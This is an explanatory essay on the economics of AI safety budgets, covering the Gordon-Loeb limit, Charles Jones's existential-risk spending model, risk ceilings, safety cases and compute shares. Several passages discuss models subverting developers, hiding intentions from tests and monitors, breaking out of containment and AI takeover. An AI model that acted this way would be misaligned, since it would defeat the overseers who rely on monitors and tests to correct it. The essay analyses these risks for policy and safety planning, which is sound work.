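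The example also shows that a very uncertain estimate can be useful. Even if all the loss estimates were four times too high, the safeguard would prevent $10.5 million of damage, just enough to cover its cost. Leadership could therefore approve it on public-interest grounds without knowing whether the true loss was $60 million or $240 million. If the safeguard cost $40 million, the decision would depend on where in that range the true loss fell.

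### The Gordon-Loeb limit on spending

After estimating its expected loss, a developer still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a model for this decision in information security, and people often quote it as a rule that a company should spend no more than 37% of its expected loss.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets out the original version. A company faces an attack with probability p. The attack succeeds with probability v, the company's vulnerability, and a success costs ℓ. The expected loss is therefore v × p × ℓ. If the company spends z on security, its vulnerability falls from v to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise

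Net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × p × ℓ − z

Gordon and Loeb assumed that more spending always reduces vulnerability, but that each dollar achieves less than the one before. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. They worked out the answer for two families of functions:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how productive the spending is. In the second family, each equal sum of money removes the same fraction of the loss that is left. If E is the expected loss before any spending and k is the rate at which spending reduces it, the remaining loss is E × e^(−kz). Setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

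z = ln(kE) / k, so z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

The fraction on the right is at most 1/e, or about 37%, which it reaches when kE = e. In the first family, the maximum is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows.

The table applies the second family to an expected loss of $100 million.

| Spending needed to halve the remaining loss | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
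| $5 million | $19 million | $7 million |
| $20 million | $36 million | $29 million |
| $50 million | $24 million | $72 million |
| $80 million | nothing | $100 million |

The best amount to spend comes close to 37% only when protection is neither very cheap nor very expensive, so the figure is an upper limit and a poor target. A little spending removes most of the loss if protection is very cheap, and protection isn't worth buying if it is very expensive. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) adds that extra spending may not be worthwhile when a system is already hard to break into.

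It's also easy to apply the percentage to the wrong loss. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) correctly states the limit as a share of expected loss, but then describes it as 37% of "potential losses". A 5% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, so the ceiling is about $37 million. Applying the percentage to the full $2 billion would raise it to nearly $740 million.

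The limit depends on the shape of the two families, and safety work can easily have a different shape. Suppose thieves could copy a developer's model through any of ten weak points, and fixing all ten would cost $60 million and remove an expected loss of $100 million. Fixing nine would achieve almost nothing, because the thieves would use the tenth. The developer should spend the $60 million, which is 60% of its expected loss.

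The Gordon-Loeb limit can also fail when attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also decides how much to invest. The defender's best investment may then be as high as the full loss from a breach, and the Gordon-Loeb answer is too low over a broad range of starting vulnerabilities. This matters for AI misuse because criminals who fail to get past a safeguard can try again with a different method.

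*'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) points out that the original model also covers a single period and a single asset, and counts only financial benefits. A research project that reduces losses for five years should therefore be compared with five years of expected loss. The model assumes the company is indifferent to risk, so the limit doesn't hold for a company that would pay extra to avoid bankruptcy.

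*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies the limit to companies that use AI agents. It advises them to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controlling what the agents do, and describes anything above that as over-insuring. That is too strict for controls that work only when they are complete, or that face attackers who adapt. It argues more soundly that a company with no record of what its agents did can't estimate the harm they might cause, so it can't tell whether it is spending too much or too little.

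The ceiling also depends heavily on whose losses count. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Gordon and colleagues extended the model to include losses to outsiders, and found that such losses raise the best level of spending by at most 37% of their expected value. In the ransomware example, the developer's own expected loss of $7 million gives a ceiling of $2.6 million. The other $133 million in expected losses that its AI model adds falls on outsiders, and counting it could raise the ceiling by up to $49 million. The $10 million safeguard is far above the developer's own ceiling but well below the combined ceiling of about $52 million.

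## Pricing research whose effect is unknown: Charles Jones's model

A developer can estimate how much misuse a safeguard blocks by testing it against known attacks, but it has no comparable test for a research project. A three-year attempt to detect deception in AI models may find nothing, or it may produce a method that every developer adopts, and leadership has to fund it before anyone knows which.

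Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) what share of its income the United States should spend to make it less likely that AI kills everyone. No developer has a budget on that scale, but anyone pricing safety research needs much the same inputs: the size of the risk, the value of avoiding it, and how far spending can reduce it.

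### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount that a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a figure of roughly $10 million when they write safety rules.

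If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

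The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. To find the best amount to spend, Jones also needed to know how much of the risk the money would remove.

### Consumption today against survival

In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety reduces the first term and raises the second. The person should stop when the satisfaction lost by spending the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival. Each further dollar reduces satisfaction by more than the one before, so even someone who values life very highly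 wouldn't spend everything on safety.

Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 give the risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

- δ₀ is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything.
- φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. The rest, (1 − φ)δ₀, remains however much people spend.
- N is the number of people and x is what each of them spends, so Nx is total spending.
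- α is how effective the spending is. A higher α makes the removable part of the risk shrink faster.

The exponential has the same shape as the second Gordon-Loeb family.

Few people have an intuition about α, so Jones replaced it with ξ, which is easier to judge. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if a country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. If the danger arrives after T years, then αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

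| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Fraction of this removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value placed on future generations | none | none |

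In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP achieves half of that reduction, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

### The results

With the baseline inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. In a $31 trillion economy, that's about $4.9 trillion a year.

The best level of spending depends heavily on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured. If a year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, αN falls from 6.9 to 2.2, and the best spending falls to 7.2% of GDP, or about $2.2 trillion a year. If a year's GDP would remove only 10%, the best spending is zero. Greater effectiveness can also lower the best level of spending. At 80%, it is 12.5% of GDP, less than at the baseline, because the first few years' spending removes most of the removable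 risk.

To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When he also counted one future generation as large as the present one, the average was 18.4%. When he instead let the risk go as high as 10%, the average was 20.7%.

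The best spending is zero when the very first dollar isn't worth giving up. Jones derives an approximate condition for this:

ξ × T × W < 1

W is the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of income. At the baseline, W is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were one-fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing.

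### An apparent error in the cost

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year fails a simple cost-benefit check. Over ten years it adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be that the model counts the effect of ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would.

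| Risk with no spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share of GDP, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0% |
| 2% | 23% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 40% | 16% |

On the corrected figures, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The same correction would lower the simulated average and leave far more than a third of the simulations at zero. Jones's rough figure of 5% a year avoids this problem because it spreads the $100,000 over twenty years, but it assumes that the money removes the entire risk.

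The case for large spending is weaker but still holds if the risk is higher than 1%, people place a higher value on survival or research is more effective. For example, if people value one future generation as they do in Jones's variant, a 1% risk still justifies spending about 2.7% of GDP a year. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which describes a separate model by two other economists, also concludes that even low probabilities of catastrophe justify very large investments in safety. In some of its scenarios, the typical person would rather not develop the technology at all.

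### Why a developer would spend less

In Jones's model, the typical person pays for safety on the understanding that everyone else pays the same amount, so the risk function contains Nx rather than x. One person who spent $5,000 alone would barely reduce the risk. A developer's spending does reduce it, but other people get most of the benefit.

Many of the people who benefit from safety research are outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The benefits of a research project that prevents an accident in 2031 are all three. Nobody can identify the people it saved, and those people will never pay the developer.

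A company's safety research also benefits its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that findings spread especially easily when they are ideas rather than equipment, and that a company has to pay the full cost of exploratory research before it learns whether there is anything to find.

Tests of AI models have the same problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that once a good benchmark is public, one group's use of it doesn't prevent another's, so whoever paid for it collects only a fraction of its value. The cost also keeps rising, because testing more capable models requires harder questions.

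The gap can become large. Suppose a project costs $40 million now and, if it works, will cut the yearly probability of a $10 billion accident at each of five developers by 0.2 percentage points for five years, starting in the third year. Each developer bears a quarter of the cost of its own accidents (less if bankruptcy would cap what it pays), and the discount rate is 10% a year.

| Benefits counted | Value per year if the project works | Value today if the project works | Chance of success needed to cover the cost |
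|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, at all five developers | $100 million | $313 million | 13% |
| All losses, at the funding developer only | $20 million | $63 million | 64% |
| The funding developer's own share | $5 million | $16 million | impossible |

The project is worth funding for society if it has at least a 13% chance of working, but the developer would lose money on it even if success were certain. Delay matters less here than the other two causes, but without discounting, society's threshold would fall to 8%.

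Sharing the cost closes part of the gap. If all five developers paid $8 million each, the project would be worthwhile to each of them at a 51% chance of success. This accounts for the benefit to rivals but not to outsiders, so the developers would still reject a project with a 30% chance of success, even though society should want it. American nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They founded a joint institute to inspect plants and conduct research because they had realised that an accident at one company's plant would damage them all. Frontier developers may also share a reputation, which would give each of them some reason to make its rivals safer, but also a temptation to let the others pay.

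In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones also called the race between developers a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that slowing down alone would change little, so it may as well keep racing. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would work like the cost-sharing in the example, except that no developer could refuse to pay and the government could take outsiders' losses into account.

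### Objections to the inputs

The effectiveness of the research is the weakest input. Jones offers no evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and it's hard to imagine what the evidence would look like. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted *New York Times* column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably leaves out most of what developers spend. Even so, estimating what $300 billion a year would achieve means extrapolating far beyond past spending.

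The shape of the curve is also a guess. Like the Gordon-Loeb formulas, it assumes that the first dollar achieves the most, but research may take a large team and several failed attempts before it achieves anything.

Jones answers that his conclusion doesn't depend on one value for effectiveness. His simulations include cases in which spending is almost useless, and he told Gilson that although he can't give the exact amount, "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This is a fair response to someone who disputes the 50%, but the average across the simulations depends on the range he chose, and he had no more evidence for a range of 0% to 99% than for 50%. The apparent error in the cost also makes high effectiveness more important to his argument than he assumed.

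The probability of extinction is also contested. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises several possible biases in the survey, including the effect of a question's wording. Lashkari also quotes a critic who called the survey's backers a "well-funded panic campaign". Jones replies that nobody has to accept the survey, because his baseline is only 1% and large spending is worthwhile "even if the probability is 1%". That reply no longer works if ten years of spending is compared with ten years of effect, because the argument then needs a probability closer to the survey's figures.

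Uncertainty about the probability can favour spending more. Lashkari notes that some people dislike not knowing the odds and prefer to plan for the worst plausible case. If the plausible range were 0.1% to 10%, they would plan for 10%, and optimal spending under the corrected model would be 16% of GDP.

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions the value Jones places on a life. She agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as the sum of all the individual lives. As a test case, she estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on asteroid defense, which cut the chance of losing the whole population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million,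 ten times as much.

Chevalier's estimate is rough, and low spending may only mean that governments spend too little. But it gives reason to doubt that a board would accept a value of $10 million a life. She adds that a country, like a developer, keeps only part of the benefit of preventing a global disaster. People who stay at home in a pandemic mainly protect themselves, so the Covid comparison probably exaggerates what a country would pay to protect everyone on Earth.

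Something other than money may limit the research. At $1 million per researcher, 1% of American GDP would pay for 310,000 people, while Glass.ai counted 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), one commenter worries that $100 billion a year would do net harm, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the risk worse. Another points out that some charities save a life for about $5,000, so a project can be worth its cost and still be a poor use of the money.

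Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. If he is right, most of the sacrifice would be delay, which a research budget doesn't include. Jones leaves the question open, asking in his slides whether the best strategy is to slow down and invest in research, or to concentrate on narrow uses of AI such as medicine. He also says there that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify, which is a more modest claim than the model's result.

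A developer can avoid some of these problems by paying for research in stages. Lashkari notes that information about the danger arrives over time, while Jones's model makes a single decision at the start. Suppose the $40 million project has only a 10% chance of success. Its expected benefit to society is $31 million, which is less than its cost, so nobody should fund it all at once. But if a $3 million pilot study could reliably show whether the method works, the developer would spend the $40 million only in the one case in ten where it does. The expected benefit after costs is then 10% × ($313 million − $40 million) − $3 million, or about $24 million. A less reliable pilot would be worth less, and even the reliable one wouldn't pay for a developer that counts only its own losses.

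## Setting a limit on risk and dividing it up

Jones's method needs a dollar value for a life, and critics dispute the one he uses. A company can set a risk budget without putting a price on the harm. The safety team then only has to show that the company would exceed its own limit without a safeguard, not that the safeguard is worth more than it costs.

### An annual limit split three ways

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year of a major incident, meaning a large attack by one of its AI systems on outsiders' computers. It allots 0.3 percentage points of this to training, 0.3 to its employees' own use of the models, and 0.4 to models it has released. Its analysts estimate the current risks at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 points. That adds up to 2.2, so the developer has to remove 1.2 points. They then rank the available measures by cost per unit of risk removed:

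| Measure | Activity | Risk removed (points) | Annual cost | Cost per 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut training clusters off from the internet | Training | 0.4 | $8 million | $2 million |
| Restrict what internal agents can access | Internal use | 0.3 | $9 million | $3 million |
| Monitor customers' agents | Release | 0.5 | $30 million | $6 million |
| Monitor training runs | Training | 0.1 | $12 million | $12 million |
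| Delay each release for more tests | Release | 0.2 | $50 million | $25 million |

The first three measures bring the total risk down to 1% for $47 million, but training is still at 0.4 points, which is 0.1 above its share, while internal use is 0.1 below. If the shares are fixed, the training team has to spend another $12 million on monitoring. If leadership lets training use the spare 0.1 points from internal use, the company meets its limit without that spending.

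The ranking assumes that the measures don't overlap. But monitoring a training run probably removes less risk once the run has no internet connection, so the analysts would have to redo the table after each purchase.

A limit also implies a price for the harm, even if nobody states one. The developer paid $30 million to remove 0.5 points, which makes financial sense only if the incident would cost at least $6 billion. It then declined to pay $12 million to remove another 0.1 point, which makes sense only if the incident would cost less than $12 billion. A director who thinks the incident would cost $50 billion should therefore ask for a lower limit. Setting a limit doesn't end the disagreement about price, but directors can often agree on a limit without settling it.

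### Limits in company policies

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for limits of this kind in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They drew on other industries and observed that AI companies seemed to set limits on capability rather than risk. They discuss how a company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing its estimated risk with the threshold, or indirectly, to help set rules that are easier to apply.

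Capability thresholds are easier to apply because a company can test whether a model can, for example, find and exploit an unknown software flaw. But they don't determine how much a company should spend on safety once a model reaches one, because two developers could adopt the same threshold and still accept risks that differ by a factor of ten. According to METR, frontier safety policies are meant to keep risks at "an acceptable level", which also leaves open how much risk to accept.

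OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no numerical limit on its probability. OpenAI may not deploy a model with a High capability until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a Critical capability, this requirement also applies during development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which leadership can approve or reject. The expected loss from a $200 billion disaster is $200 million a year if its annual probability is 0.1%, and $2 billion a year if it is 1%. Leadership therefore can't tell from the "sufficiently minimized" standard whether a safety team's request for $500 million is far too much or far too little.

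In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which is built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether safeguards are adequate and whether a lead is significant are both matters of judgement.

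### Safety cases before training runs

Some developers ask for a written argument, called a safety case, instead of a number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

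OpenAI applied the idea to training on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they leave out internal and external deployment.

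According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, including the research lead or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the training run. The executives who run the training would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, the run would pause automatically.

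These rules give research managers the same reason to pay for safety evidence that release rules give product teams. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips, at $2 per chip per hour, has to wait two weeks because the tests for its safety case are unfinished. If the chips stand idle, the delay costs $6.7 million. A testing team that costs $3 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one such delay.

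How much protection the vetoes add depends on whether the reviewers think independently. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and they judge independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on one team's summary, they could all miss it almost half the time. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, also proposes vetoes for the board and technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. It calls OpenAI's list a good one to aspire to, but expresses doubt that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

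A safety case could in principle supply the probabilities that a risk budget needs. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that the models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

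Suppose the evidence on the first three claims leaves a 4% chance that a model would attempt subversion, and the evidence on the fourth leaves a 5% chance that monitors would miss it. The probability of an undetected attempt is then 4% × 5% = 0.2%, which fits within the 0.3 points for training in the earlier example. But a model that can hide its intentions from tests may also be good at hiding them from monitors. If monitors would miss half of such a model's attempts, the probability rises to 2%, twice the company's entire annual limit.

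By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. These stages match the split in the worked example, but OpenAI says it judges each by whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. The company relies most on containment and monitoring in the research stage, when it is least sure that a model is aligned. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

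### A monthly ceiling and minimum compute shares

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that the US government set the limit. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of human control) per month for each company. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

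The 1% comes from a worked example. The group supposes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Safety cases and a ceiling might reduce that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this averages roughly 1% per company per month.

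The total risk depends on how many months the companies take. Three companies at a monthly ceiling of 1% each create a combined risk of about 3% a month, or 42% over 18 months. But the ceiling is meant to slow the companies down. If it stretched the period to 30 months, the total would rise to 60%, and keeping it to 40% would require a monthly ceiling of just under 0.6% per company. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

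The group also proposes minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. That leaves 5% for research that makes models more capable. Safety would receive five-sixths of the compute that doesn't serve customers, whereas Anthropic reported spending 6% of its research compute on safety. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

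Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share of their compute, to stop them from relabelling capability research as safety work. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company may also keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

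Fixed shares are easier to audit than a probability, but they don't reward a company for developing AI more safely. Under a risk ceiling, a company could gain from switching to an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient, because its lower assessed risk would let it do other work that the ceiling would otherwise rule out. Fixed shares also provide most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks that time is less valuable.

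AI Futures Project concedes that a ceiling on risk may not reward long-term alignment research. A company with an assessed risk of 0.9% a month has no reason to start a three-year project that won't reduce its risk until the end. The government could give it a reason by announcing that the ceiling will fall to 0.5% in three years.

The policies and proposals put numbers on quite different things:

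| Policy or proposal | What it puts a number on | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The size of a severe harm | Whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | No overall level of risk | Whether the evidence justifies the run |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No size of lead that would require a pause | Whether its lead is significant |
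| AI Futures Project's risk ceiling | The probability of catastrophe, 1% per company per month | The assessors' estimates |
| AI Futures Project's compute minimums | 70% for customers, 25% for safety | Which safety results may stay secret |

### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A company that has agreed to give safety more compute must take it from somewhere, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two possible sources. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reverses the logic of a risk budget by having a regulator limit the cost and then minimize the probability of catastrophe within that limit.

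The model has one lab and three uses of compute. At the start, 45% serves customers, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. With these shares, the lab takes 18 months to get from automated coding to the most capable AI in the model. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and its probability in any month is roughly

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

- F is the capability of the lab's best model.
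- h is the risk from each month spent with a model of that capability.
- k is the risk from each increase in capability, however fast it happens.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves every later risk.

Slower research therefore keeps the lab at each level of capability for longer, which adds to the risk from h, but it also gives safety researchers more time to build up S before the lab reaches the dangerous levels.

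The regulator caps the services that customers lose at 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Customers value each extra unit of compute less than the last, so the lab can take about 22% of their compute while reducing the value they receive by only 11.5%. That raises the safety share from 5% to about 14.8%.

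If the lab takes the compute from customers, they receive less service during the 18 months, but research stays on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. If the chips used for capability research can also serve customers, customers wait longer for those too, because the research finishes later.

Gan compares how much each source reduces the risk, added up over the whole period, for each unit of service that customers lose:

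| Once capability research is finished | Compute from customers | Compute from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the freed chips can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| None of the freed chips can | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

If customers can use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the research ends, they are a cheaper source of compute than capability research. If they can use less, the lab should take compute from capability research as well. Gan points out that Anthropic's filings support both possibilities. The company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that it could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

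The threshold rises above 100% if customers can lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, because each further chip taken from them hurts them more than the one before. Capability research is then the cheaper source whatever happens to the freed chips. It also becomes the cheaper source if it starts with more than about 64% of compute, because taking a little from it then causes so little delay. Gan says one lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of compute spending outside paying customers, which would favour taking the compute from research. But some of that 73% must already go to safety and other internal uses, and a table in the paper also gives a range for Anthropic in which customers could account for as much as 38%. That would leave 62%, just below the 64% needed.

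With the original shares and limits, taking the compute from customers and spending more of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early spending helps because knowledge gained at the start reduces the risk in every later month. Letting the lab also cut capability research lowers the 51% figure by less than one percentage point.

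All of these numbers follow from assumed parameters. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure, and Gan chose 25% as a lower case. To estimate how well safety research works, Gan takes the group's other guess, that the risk could fall to 40%, and interprets the drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. The model therefore assumes that safety research is productive. If research into deceptive models found nothing useful, customers would lose 11.5% of their services and the risk would barely change. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the most capable AI arrives, and that a regulator can enforce the shares on a single lab whose rivals don't react.

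The comparison between the two sources is more reliable than the probabilities, because the 63.5% threshold is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%. An executive who thinks both figures are absurd can still use the argument to decide which group should give up chips. To do so, leadership mostly needs to know how research cuts would affect the schedule and whether its training clusters could serve customers. Its engineers can probably estimate both.

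### Choosing, measuring and keeping the limit

The AI Futures Project based its ceiling on the risk it thinks the United States could achieve without losing its lead, which isn't necessarily a risk anyone would call acceptable. The group calls 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Spread over the hours in a month, a 1% risk is nearly 14,000 times that limit, and the event would be far worse.

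Critics also object to basing the limit on what a developer finds achievable. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who takes OpenAI's position to be that its training must go ahead and that it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks outsiders expect OpenAI not to train until it can guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. The newsletter itself argues that some damage is acceptable if OpenAI pays for it and can easily afford to. This is a sensible rule for ordinary break-ins, but it sets no limit for a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

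A company also has to be able to measure whether it is within its limit, which is hard when a limit on catastrophic risk is low enough to matter. It would need about 25 years without a catastrophe before its record alone could show, with 95% confidence, that its monthly risk was no higher than 1%. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over a few months. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

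Assessors would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, and companies would have a strong incentive to influence it. Suppose three assessors with equal weight estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.5%, so the company fails. If it persuades the government to drop the third assessor as an outlier, the average falls to 0.75% and the company passes, although its models have not changed.

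The assessors also need access and money. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. IFP, a think tank, recommends giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year so that the government can understand automated AI research and respond to it. That is less than half the $200 million that monitoring with a 20% overhead would add to a $1 billion compute bill, so better measurement would cost much less than the safeguards it would help to assess.

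Competition may lead a developer to loosen even a well-measured limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Anthropic's condition about a significant lead also makes its restraint depend on its rivals.

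Conditions like these reduce what a safety team can ask for. Suppose a missing safeguard would delay a model by ten weeks, at $20 million a week. If leadership is certain to enforce the pause, the safeguard is worth up to $200 million to the product team. If leadership will pause only when the company has a significant lead, and everyone puts the chance of that at 30%, that falls to $60 million, even though the danger is the same.

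The conditions are defensible because one developer's restraint can raise the risk at others. Suppose three developers each have a limit of 1% a year, and two of them let their risk rise to 3%. If the third keeps to its limit, the total is about 7%, compared with 9% if it follows them. But if its restraint sends customers to the other two and adds half a point to the risk at each, the total is 8%. Keeping the limit still lowers the total, but only by half as much as it lowers the company's own risk, and the company bears the whole cost. That justifies some flexibility, but not dropping the limit whenever a competitor is close.

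A national limit has the same weakness. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group would relax the American limit if China accelerated, so a developer couldn't count on it lasting through a multi-year research project.

Shared standards would help, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI has also proposed common capability limits, which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from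 internal code, so a rival asked to slow down because of them couldn't check them.

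## What the Hugging Face breach cost OpenAI

Most of the disasters that a safety budget guards against have never happened, so leadership has to rely on estimates. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is an exception, and it shows which costs a company can count afterwards and how much one event changes what the company is willing to spend on safety.

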